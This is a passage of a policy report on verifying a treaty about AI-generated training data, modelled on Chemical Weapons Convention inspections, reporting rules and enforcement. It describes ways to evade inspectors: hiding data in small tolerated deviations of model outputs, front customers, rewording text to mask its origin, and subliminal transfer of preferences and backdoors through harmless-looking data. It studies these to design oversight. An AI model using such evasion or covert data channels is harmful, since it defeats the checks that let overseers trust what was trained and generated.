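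A provider could still hide data in its answers by exploiting the small differences that inspectors have to tolerate. The designers estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out 32 billion tokens of text in about seven hours. But a provider that wants to pass text to another developer doesn't need to hide it. It can open a customer account for that developer and send the text as ordinary answers, all logged and genuine.

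The device also misses text that stays in the building, such as worked solutions that a provider generates and trains on in the same data centre. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device detects hidden work only when its results leave the site. They are studying additional taps on the connections between chips. If the provider secretly trained a new model on those solutions and put it into service under the old name, rerunning would expose the change. But the provider could declare the new model without disclosing the text used to train it.

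### When the equipment could be ready

The rerun has to happen in a place that holds both the provider's model and its customers' text, and that both sides trust not to leak either. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led review by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this a neutral mutually verified data centre. The parties to an agreement would build, maintain and guard it together. Inspectors would also have to examine the provider's own hardware and then monitor it continuously, to make sure nobody had installed a way round the checks.

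The Oxford review concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after a few years of serious effort. Equipment outside the AI chips, such as network devices, might take only several months of focused work to design and install. New security features on the chips would take several years to become widespread, and it would be hard to prove that they had no hidden functions. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a program on private data and see only the result. These could support a version of the scheme sooner.

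*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, gives a wider range of dates. It estimates that data centres could start keeping suitable logs in under a year, while partial rerunning would take one to five years to develop. Secure hardware that monitors or restricts what chips do would generally take two to five years, though developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. These estimates date from November 2024 and concern training runs. MIRI's *Summary*, updated for 2026, still describes trusted computing facilities as a good target for research.

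An agreement signed soon would depend at first on people reading logs and code on site. MIRI argues that greater access can often make up for immature technology, and suggests having inspectors live at the data centre and limiting their contact with their own governments.

### The same solution for a customer and for training

A chemist can test a sample from a tank to tell thiodiglycol from mustard agent, and a solvent factory has no legitimate reason to hold a tank of mustard agent. An inspector can establish which model wrote a page in an AI provider's log, but the page may not show why it was produced. If it is a worked solution to a geometry problem, a student may have asked for it, or the provider's own staff may have ordered it as a training example. The text could be identical in both cases and would pass the rerun either way. Its purpose can also change, because the provider can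 copy a student's answer into a training set a year after delivering it.

Judging what a text is for is the hardest part of applying the chemical model to text. Factory inspectors can at least track a drum that looks innocent, but copying text leaves nothing missing from the provider's stock, and a large provider can justify almost any quantity. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari compare inspection rules in 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and describe a related problem. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than simply check whether a substance is present.

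The circumstances of an order may reveal more about its purpose than its content does. A developer whose model solves a problem once in fifty tries has to send the same problem dozens of times. Its prompts are likely to follow a template and concentrate on a few valuable skills. The answers go to a storage system or a checking program, and no person reads most of them. Anthropic linked the accounts in the campaigns against Claude, which is good evidence that a provider can sometimes recognise bulk collection by an outsider.

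But many ordinary customers behave the same way. A company choosing between two models may repeatedly send both the same test problems. A bank summarizing a million contracts uses one template and stores the results. If each answer is 2,000 tokens, the provider in the example generates 20 billion answers a year, so a program that wrongly flagged 1% of innocent answers would flag 200 million. Judging whole accounts instead of single answers would reduce the number of false flags, but someone would still have to ask thousands of businesses what they were doing.

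A provider collecting training data for itself may not need a bulk job. It can train on answers it has already delivered, keeping only those that customers rated highly or whose code ran without errors. Nothing about the original requests would be unusual, because they were real requests.

Inspectors would have a better chance when the provider trains a model. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rerunning parts of a declared training run in a trusted data centre could confirm practically everything about it, including the data. Inspectors could then search that data for text that also appears in the generation logs. A match would be direct evidence that the provider had trained on its model's output. The search would work best for exact or close copies and less well for text that another model had rewritten, and it would depend on the provider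 declaring the run.

### Harmless-looking data that changes a model

An inspector who has the training data can still misjudge it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a small open model when the preference was for certain animals.

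Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design. They instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. After this training, the student can be much more likely to name cats when they ask about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. Researchers still disagree about the reason. One proposal is that when a model becomes more likely to write a word such as "owl", it also becomes more likely to write certain unrelated numbers, which then appear more often in the lists.

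The effect was fragile in these experiments. One student, trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, named wolves about 50% of the time when it had the same standing instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it did so 13% of the time, not far above the 9% for an untrained model. The effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. It disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's parameters. Nief and colleagues concluded that LoRA itself was responsible for the effect.

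In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in November that this conclusion was too strong. They tuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) separately for each size of add-on. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, the student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, and the fully trained student 3%. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new lists. The same data can have almost no effect in one training run and a large effect in another, so an inspector cannot judge a dataset without knowing how the developer will train on it.

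Removing text that hints at the preference does not always stop students from learning it. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and another model deletes every answer in which it finds even a subtle sign of the preference. Students still acquire the preference. Later researchers found that faint traces had survived the filter and that people and models could often spot them, so a careful reader has some chance of detecting the preference in this case.

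Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or country. Skill at mathematics or programming would matter more for a treaty on generated training data, but there is less evidence that skills can spread this way. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and others that reports the transfer of learned capabilities and of backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

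The effect also depends on how the two models are related. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that it is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, although it can cross between models if the prompts cover a wide range of subjects. A rival that trains an unrelated model on Claude's answers would therefore probably gain little from the effect. A developer that uses one version of its model to train the next is best placed to benefit, and it can do so without sending any text off-site.

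Reading a dataset is therefore not enough to show that it is harmless. But half a million lists of random numbers would be odd in a company's training data, and inspectors could reasonably ask why anyone wanted them.

### Marks in text and in the models trained on it

A provider can also mark its text so that it can recognise the text later. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that slightly changes the model's choice of words. Before the model picks each token, the software combines a secret key with the previous few tokens and uses the result to put a quarter of the vocabulary on a "green list". It then raises the green tokens' scores slightly, so the model picks them more often. The list changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing unusual. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

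In unmarked text, about 25% of the tokens should be green. If the mark raises this to 40%, a passage of 50 tokens will have about 20 green tokens instead of 12 or 13. Unmarked text would reach 20 by chance a little more than 1% of the time. A passage of 200 tokens will have about 80 instead of 50, and the probability of that by chance is about two in a million. A few paragraphs can therefore be enough to detect the mark, if the model was fairly free to choose its words.

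Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to mark generated content wherever technically feasible, Free Press Journal reports. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August have marked their text from launch. The marks apply wherever Anthropic offers those models.

A watermark gives evidence of origin but not of purpose. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release written by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, Anthropic says that detection works poorly on short samples and that its key cannot identify text from other companies' models. The mark is also weaker in factual passages, which leave less choice of words. The same is probably true of mathematics and code,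 so the mark may be weakest in the text most useful for training. Rewriting can weaken it further, and many open models add no mark.

Marks are more useful if they can be detected in a new model trained on marked text. Sander and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 100,000 marked instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, then trained another model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The second model's own output contained only a weak trace of the mark, so they fed marked text through it and examined which token it favoured next at each position. By scoring up to millions of tokens this way, they could detect the training when only 5% of the data was marked, with a result that would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

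The test works without a record of exactly which answers the other developer used. It still worked when the training data included only one in a thousand of the marked answers the researchers had on file. That matters for a provider with billions of logged answers, since a developer would probably have used only a few of them. The most sensitive version of the test needs direct access to the suspect model, which inspectors could demand under a treaty but a commercial rival could not.

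*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark a student model that receives only numerical scores from its teacher. The mark appears in the form of the student's answers and in how the student solves problems. Further training does not erase the mark, though deliberate attempts to remove it weaken it. This method could help with cases like DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader.

Finding this kind of mark in a new model is the nearest equivalent to finding mustard agent in a tank, because it is evidence of what someone did with the text. It is weaker evidence of a violation, because a treaty would probably allow some in-house distillation and the test does not measure precisely how much text a developer used. Sander and colleagues also tested a short, late stage of training. The same text mixed into trillions of tokens of pretraining data would be a much smaller share and presumably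 harder to detect. Inspectors would also need to know that the provider marks text it generates for itself. Rerunning could help them check this, because the mark affects which token the model should have picked.

### Other people's secrets

To investigate purpose, inspectors need to read what people wrote, and prompts contain medical questions, draft contracts and unreleased software. An AI provider's logs would therefore expose the secrets of customers who have no say in the inspection, whereas a chemical plant's invoices mostly expose the company's own business.

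Parts of managed access would work at a data centre. The provider could give inspectors the totals for each account without the customer's name, and hide its own code. Inspectors could also choose a few records at random and read them with the personal details blacked out. But they could not rerun the redacted records, because the model's choice of each token depends on all the text before it, and deleting one name can change every later choice.

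In privacy-preserving checks, software reads the data so that inspectors don't have to. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the provider uses hashes to commit to its data, which goes encrypted to the neutral data centre. A program that both sides have reviewed runs the comparison there and releases only the result, for example that all 3,200 records matched. Inspectors can add tests whose content they keep secret, so that the provider cannot prepare for them.

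For checking quantities, this is better than managed access in almost every way, since inspectors need only a number or a confirmation. It works less well for establishing purpose. If the program flags 2% of accounts as possible bulk collection, someone has to find out whether they are by reading some of the text or questioning the customers. Harack and colleagues leave governments to decide whether people should step in when automated checks are ambiguous. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few inspectors read the flagged records inside the neutral data centre, with names removed, and take out only their conclusions.

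These checks hide everything in theory but may not in practice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a model's parameters and code could become as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons, and a government might refuse to send them to any shared facility. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the main political obstacle to some agreements.

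Storage creates a further risk, because the provider would have to keep its customers' text for as long as inspectors might ask for it. Streamed answers carry about 200 bytes of packaging per token, according to Cankaya and colleagues, so the provider in the example would need about 8,000 terabytes of storage a year for its answers alone. A large data centre can easily store that much, but the archive would be a tempting target for thieves, and many businesses want providers to delete their prompts quickly.

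### Choosing which data centres to inspect

An AI inspectorate could rank data centres with a score that multiplies several risk factors, as the OPCW does for factories making unlisted chemicals. The amount of text should not dominate, since the largest sites may be writing mostly search summaries. One possible formula is

score = √N × K × T × H × U × A

| Factor | Meaning | Illustrative values |
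|---|---|---|
| N | Number of AI chips, in thousands | The count itself |
| K | Strongest model on the site | 1 if far behind the best; 3 if close; 7 if among the best |
| T | Training on the site, or at another site with a fast connection to it | 1 if none; 3 if any |
| H | Share of written text that stays with the provider or its affiliates | 1 if below 5%; 3 if 5% or more |
| U | Share of chip capacity that the provider cannot account for | 1 if below 10%; 3 if 10% or more |
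| A | Years since the last inspection | 1 to 3; 3 if never inspected |

The provider in the example has 10,000 chips, trains its own models and keeps 10% of the text it generates. About 24% of its chip capacity is unaccounted for. If its model is among the best and nobody has inspected the site, the score is about 3.2 × 7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or roughly 1,800. A site with 100,000 chips that runs only a small search model, has good records and was inspected last year scores 10. The values are arbitrary, and an inspectorate would have to adjust them based on what it found.

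The square root keeps very large sites from crowding out smaller ones. Exempting small sites would be simpler, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that developers may learn to link many of them for a single large training run, so even sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips may need monitoring. Most of the factors rely on the provider's own figures, and a provider could understate its best model's abilities or route its own work through a company that looks like a customer. Inspectors should therefore also visit some low-scoring sites, chosen at random. This kind of score cannot help with undeclared data centres.

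Inspectors could use the score both to choose which sites to visit and to decide where to rerun more records, since they can ask for the data behind a hash without travelling. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement that relies mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with inspectors visiting the most important sites routinely and others when something looks wrong. In the treaties they studied, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other directly.

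Remote checks would also require fewer staff, since a few specialists could supervise millions of automated reruns. Staff may be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years' service, so it regularly loses experienced people. Experienced people would still have to decide whether a customer with a million geometry problems is a publisher or a front for another developer, and AI companies would want to hire many of them.

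## Activity that nobody declares

The Secretariat picks factories for routine inspection from the lists that governments send it, so a plant missing from those lists cannot be selected. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes routine inspections as a way to confirm declared data and check that declared sites follow the rules. Trapp, a chemist who worked at the Secretariat for 13 years, adds that spot checks suit chemistry better than the strict accounting that nuclear inspectors use. Inspectors may notice an undeclared plant next to a declared one, but the routine rules don't let them search elsewhere.

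### Syria's incomplete declaration

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an area outside Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes, but Russia and the United States agreed instead on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded to the Convention on 14 September 2013, and the Convention took effect there a month later.

According to the Associated Press (2026), Syria claimed to have chemical weapons at 26 locations when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations took about a year to eliminate the declared stockpile of some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

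The Secretariat soon doubted that Syria's declaration was complete. The OPCW reports that Syria had amended it 19 times by the end of 2023. The amendments added a production facility, four research facilities, work on five more chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions. Syria had resolved four of the 24 problems the Secretariat had raised by then. In one case, inspectors found a warfare agent in large storage containers at a plant that Syria said had never made that agent. Talks between the full expert teams stopped from April 2021 to October 2023, mainly because Syria refused a visa to the OPCW's lead technical expert.

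Inspectors gained much better access after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 declared. By late May 2026, OPCW teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and found a warfare agent in buried barrels. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site that the Syrian authorities had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

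In May 2026, a team found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several of the suspected sites. Some were rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August. In October, the new government handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency.

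Many of the 100 suspected sites may turn out to be irrelevant. By late May, the OPCW had concluded only that Syria might need to declare at least four of the places it had visited. Even so, Syria kept usable weapons off its declaration for more than 12 years. The Secretariat knew for most of that time that the declaration was incomplete, because Syria's account was inconsistent and did not match the samples. Inspectors could not find the weapons until a new government let them look.

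### Nerve agents missing from the schedules

Russia's Novichok agents show a different gap, in the Convention's lists of chemicals. Soviet chemists began developing these nerve agents in the 1970s, and Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the programme, revealed their existence in 1992. The Convention opened for signature a few months later with no Novichok agent in its schedules. Inspectors later verified the destruction of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that Russia declared, finishing in September 2017.

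Six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. British officials also alluded to an undeclared part of the Russian programme, but Trapp notes that Britain never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW.

The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so Novichok weapons were always illegal. But inspectors work mainly from the schedules, the convention's lists of chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*. A plant has to report an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. A laboratory could make enough Novichok for thousands of assassinations while staying far below that threshold.

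States Parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories identified the poison as a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but was not itself on the list.

A treaty on AI-generated text that relied only on lists of models and token thresholds would lack the Convention's fallback, a ban based on purpose. Until someone added a model to the list, a developer could use it to write training data for a prohibited system without breaking any rule. The treaty would therefore need a ban based on purpose too, even though inspectors would find it much harder to enforce.

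### Inspections on demand

The Convention deals with undeclared activity through challenge inspections. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any State Party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another State Party's territory, declared or not. It sends the request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time, with the information behind its suspicion. The accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport, and it has no right to refuse them.

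The Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. It has 12 hours to decide, and stopping the inspection takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members don't vote against it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision.

The accused country can still protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under Part X of the Verification Annex, it also has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let inspectors inside the site. In the meantime, inspectors can watch the exits and inspect departing trucks, but they may not search people or private cars.

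No State Party has ever requested a challenge inspection, though governments have often suspected violations. In the Convention's early years, for example, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but didn't request an inspection. A government that makes a request may have to reveal how it learned about a site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused country can claim that they have cleared it. If the Council decides that the accuser abused the procedure, it must also consider whether the accuser should pay part of the cost. The accused country could also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser's military sites. Governments can also use a quieter procedure, in which one questions another and is entitled to an answer within ten days.

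Trapp suggests that governments did not request a challenge inspection in Syria because they feared the political risks and worried that a botched inspection would discredit the procedure. The Council had already given them an easier option in September 2013, when it told the Secretariat to inspect any further site that a State Party linked to the Syrian programme. The Director-General could decline an unwarranted request, but the Council could not block one. No government used this option either, so the Council's power to stop a challenge inspection was probably not the main obstacle.

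The Director-General instead set up two teams with Syria's consent, one to investigate reported attacks and the other to question Syria's declaration. Relying on consent got inspectors into the country but limited them to what the Syrian government, and later Russia, would support. Trapp adds that governments had never negotiated the teams' terms of reference, which exposed the teams to accusations of bias.

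Supporters of challenge inspections can argue that they deter cheating even if nobody uses them, because a government that wants to build a secret plant has to consider that inspectors might arrive within days. This is plausible for a country that cares about its reputation and has few powerful allies. There is no good way to test the argument, because governments rarely disclose weapons programmes they decided against.

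Critics can reply that a threat nobody is willing to carry out stops deterring people. Syria is good evidence for this. From 2014 on, other governments had strong grounds for suspicion and an unusually easy route to an inspection, but didn't request one. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, discussed requesting one after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma in 2018. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged States Parties to set a precedent for challenge inspections. The first request would be the hardest to make, since every government would treat it as an exceptional accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by requiring a few short-notice inspections of undeclared sites each year, so that requests become routine.

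### Whether exposure leads to punishment

Even if inspectors find a violation, other governments may do little about it. Wasil (2024) argues this in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, based on the records of the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Neither organisation can enforce its findings alone. Both depend on their members and on the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

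Wasil's first example is Iran, where whistleblowers exposed a secret nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations, the Security Council imposed sanctions, and Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later, which badly weakened the deal. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia's support protected it from stronger measures in the Security Council. Wasil also notes that the OPCW opened no official investigation after the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using chemical weapons in Ukraine.

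Wasil still thinks inspections are worth having because they give governments facts they can trust. On this view, an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely. But compliance would depend on the major powers continuing to want it. This is a serious problem for a rule on generated text, since the United States and China host most of the large AI providers and both have a veto.

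Later events in Syria mostly support Wasil's argument. In 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites behind three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve the other gaps. Syria had completed none of these steps by late May 2026, according to the OPCW. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria regained its voting rights in July, with the OPCW citing a "significant change in circumstances". The suspension had not made the old government comply, and it ended after a new government began to cooperate.

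The Convention still made cheating harder. Syria lost a stockpile it could not quickly replace, had to hide what it kept, and spent years inventing explanations for inspectors. Many of its later attacks used chlorine, an industrial chemical that is far less deadly than sarin. Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* treats this as a sign that a government can continue chemical warfare after losing its traditional agents. The use of chlorine also suggests that losing them mattered, although Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017.

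Investigators also record who was responsible for attacks. Russian vetoes ended the work of a joint OPCW–UN team that had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, so in 2018 a majority of States Parties voted to give the OPCW its own team. In 2023 that team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders on Douma, killing 43 people. Such findings can support sanctions and prosecutions even if the Security Council does not act.

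An AI agreement would impose fewer of these costs, because a developer could publicly delete a dataset and privately keep a copy.

### A chemical plant and a rack of chips

Hiding the equipment that generates text would also be easier than hiding a chemical plant. A rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips can write about a trillion tokens in a month. It draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 150 with cooling, which is no more than one fast charger for electric cars. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a month of electricity costs about $11,000. The owner could run a capable model with downloadable weights, without involving any provider.

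| Possible clue | Small nerve agent plant | One rack of AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Building with reactors, tanks and strong ventilation | Cabinet about 2.2 metres tall, plus a cooling unit |
| Deliveries | Drums or truckloads of precursors | Almost none after installation |
| Waste | Toxic residues | Heat |
| Product | Liquid in tanks or munitions | Files on a hard drive |
| Traces after removal | Contaminated soil and equipment | Unusually large power and cooling connections |

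Chemical plants often leave traces that outsiders can detect. In July 1994, people living near a compound of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo complained of foul smells. Police later found a breakdown product of sarin in the soil, but they had not yet raided the compound when the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in March 1995. A rack of chips generating text produces nothing that neighbours could smell or a laboratory could find in the soil.

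Training on the text might not expose the owner either. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 16 chips and 26 minutes to train their model on s1K. A long pretraining run for a leading model would require a much larger site.

Satellite images work well for sites of that size. Epoch AI already uses them to estimate the power capacity of the largest data centres, partly from the cooling equipment outside. A site with 1,000 racks would draw about 150 megawatts, as much as 125,000 American homes use, and its substation and rows of cooling units would be hard to disguise. A single rack would fit in the basement of an office building, and satellite images would show at most another cooling unit on the roof.

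Images and electricity records probably wouldn't reveal every undeclared site above 10 megawatts, because many ordinary factories use that much power and a government could falsify the electricity records. Even if they did, a hidden site just below the limit would have room for about 67 racks, which could produce roughly 70 trillion tokens a month. That is more than 35 times the generated part of Nemotron-CC.

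Chip records are more promising for small sites. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, and each costs billions of dollars, so a country could hardly build one in secret. Inspectors could record every new chip as it left the factory and track it from owner to owner. Having an unregistered rack of chips would then be a violation in itself, regardless of what text it had generated.

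The records would have to be extremely complete. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of the roughly 48,000 racks' worth of chips NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025, the missing 48 racks could still generate about 50 trillion tokens a month. Existing records are far less complete than that. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A register would also start with gaps because it would depend on owners to declare the chips they already had.

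Whistleblowers can report what the text is for, which neither images nor chip records show. Insiders exposed both Iran's nuclear programme and the Novichok agents. But a few engineers can generate a dataset, so fewer people might talk than in a weapons programme. They may not realise that they are breaking a rule, because the job looks like ordinary work. Those who do realise may be afraid to speak. Russia arrested and tried Mirzayanov for revealing state secrets, though it later dropped the case. A treaty would therefore need a confidential way to report violations and a promise of asylum for people who used it.

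A good tip could justify a challenge inspection, but the Convention's timetable is too slow for text. The 12 hours' notice and a wait of up to 108 hours for access could give the owner five days to prepare. Copying a trillion tokens to another country and wiping the drives would take less than a day. The owner could also truck the rack away before inspectors arrived to watch the exits, so they would find only the room and its large power supply.

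## Other reporting designs drawn from the Convention

A yearly token count is modelled on the forms that chemical producers fill in, but the Convention has other kinds of reporting that might suit AI-generated text better. Governments could require data centres to declare their capacity in broad bands, or developers to declare the generated text they train on. They could also require a signed statement of purpose for each large order, or notice before a large job begins.

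One example can illustrate all four designs. A company has a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips and a model with 100 billion active parameters. The model generates 500 billion tokens of worked solutions, a filter keeps 100 billion of them, and the company trains the next version of the model on those in a single pass. If the chips average 10% of their peak speed during generation, generating the 500 billion tokens takes about 14 hours on the whole site, or six days on a tenth of it. That is less than 0.2% of the tokens the site could generate in a year.

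### Capacity in broad bands

The Convention's lightest reporting requirements apply to sites that make unlisted organic chemicals. According to *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government lists each site's name, owner, address, main activities and approximate number of plants, and reports the year's output as under 1,000 tonnes, 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, or over 10,000 tonnes. According to UK government guidance, these sites matter for their versatile production capabilities, so the output ranges serve as a rough guide to what a site could make. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles the forms in the United States, lets a company certify that nothing has changed and expects an amendment if output rises into a higher range.

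For AI, the operator of each data centre would file the form, giving the site's owner, address and computing capacity band, and whether anyone trains models there. A suitable unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, used in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written at MIRI. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The bands could be 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000.

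Inspectors could check the band by counting chips and comparing the count with sales records. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents on their own, but are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. A dishonest operator could omit a small site, or expand from 20,000 chips to 90,000 without changing its band.

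The company in the example would tick the band from 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site in that band, running a model like the company's, could generate roughly 160 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion tokens a year, so a reader of the form would learn nothing about the 500 billion tokens. But nobody would have to define a token, read anyone's text or trust a provider's meter, and chips, unlike text, cannot be copied.

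The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. This limit hinders the production of large datasets, since such a cluster would need about two years to write the 500 billion tokens. But it could write as much text as s1K contains in about ten minutes. A developer could also divide the larger job among a hundred such clusters and finish in a week. The draft treats chips networked for a shared workload as one cluster, but these sites would hardly need a network, because each could work through its own list of problems and send in the answers afterwards.

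### Generated text used in training

Schedule 2 covers factories that consume a listed chemical as well as those that make it, according to the treaty text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. A dye maker that buys thiodiglycol and converts more than a tonne of it a year must declare that use, even though another company made the chemical. Under the same rule, a developer that trains on generated text would have to declare it, regardless of whose model generated the text.

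For each model it trained, the developer would report how much generated text it used after filtering, how many times it used that text, and which model generated it. It would also report whether it generated, bought or downloaded the text, and what kinds of tasks the text covered. The developer would file a hash of the dataset with the form so that it could not substitute a different dataset later undetected.

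This design suits text better than counting production does. A treaty on generated training data is concerned with training, so inspectors would not have to guess what a page is for. Copies would also matter less. If ten developers held the same dataset, each would have to report it when training on it. The form would not need a minimum quantity either, because there are far fewer large training runs than model answers, so even a dataset of 5 million tokens could have its own line.

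The company in the example would report 100 billion tokens, used once and written by its own model. Inspectors could rerun parts of the training and search the data for text that also appears in the company's generation logs. If the company had bought the text, inspectors could compare the reported figure with the seller's delivery records.

A dishonest developer could omit a training run, or have another model reword the text and then declare it as human writing. Even an honest developer would struggle to declare web text accurately, because the web now includes a lot of unmarked AI writing. The form would also need to exempt training runs below some size, or every student who adjusted a small model would have to fill one in. Any workable minimum would probably exclude training on s1K, which took at most about 2.5 × 10^19 operations, since the lowest reporting level in the draft treaty is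 400 times higher.

### A statement of end use for large orders

For the Convention's first three years, States Parties could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside the treaty if the buyer's government supplied an end-use certificate. The certificate had to state that the buyer would use the chemicals only for permitted purposes and would not pass them on. It also had to list the types and quantities of chemicals, their end uses, and the end users' names and addresses. The treaty still requires a similar certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals.

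An AI provider could ask for such a statement before generating more than, say, 100 billion tokens for one customer in a year. The customer would give its legal name and address, describe the work, state whether it planned to train a model on the output, and promise not to pass the text on. The provider would add the model's name and the quantity, and send the form to the national authority. A manageable number of Google's cloud customers, about 500, might have to sign, assuming customers receive one token for every eight they send.

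The authority could check that the customer exists and that the quantity matches the provider's logs. The promise not to pass the text on would offer almost no protection, because a customer who shared a copy would still have all the original text, and an inspector would find nothing missing. Large AI providers already forbid customers to train competing models on their output, and Anthropic says the campaigns against Claude broke its terms. A buyer willing to open thousands of fraudulent accounts would presumably also sign a false form, but would not need to, because each account would receive far too little text to require one.

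A signature would still be of some use later. A prosecutor would only have to show that the buyer had lied about what the text was for, not that the text was dangerous or that the buyer had harmed anyone. Customers who dropped an order when asked to sign would also be worth checking.

The design is much weaker for in-house work. An export certificate involves a seller, a buyer and two governments, any of which might notice something wrong, but the company in the example would be certifying its own order. It would truthfully state that it wanted 500 billion tokens to train its next model, and the authority would learn the quantity and purpose only because the company chose to report them.

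### Notice before a large job

The Convention requires five days' notice of new Schedule 2 work. For Schedule 1 chemicals, which are the most dangerous, a government must declare an additional facility at least 180 days before work starts there and give the same notice of planned changes (OPCW, 2020).

Six months is too long for AI, since developers release new models every few months, but five days might work. A company planning to generate more than 100 billion tokens for one dataset would report the model, the site, the dates, the number of chips, the expected quantity and the intended use. The company in the example would send its notice five days before starting a job that takes six days on a tenth of its chips.

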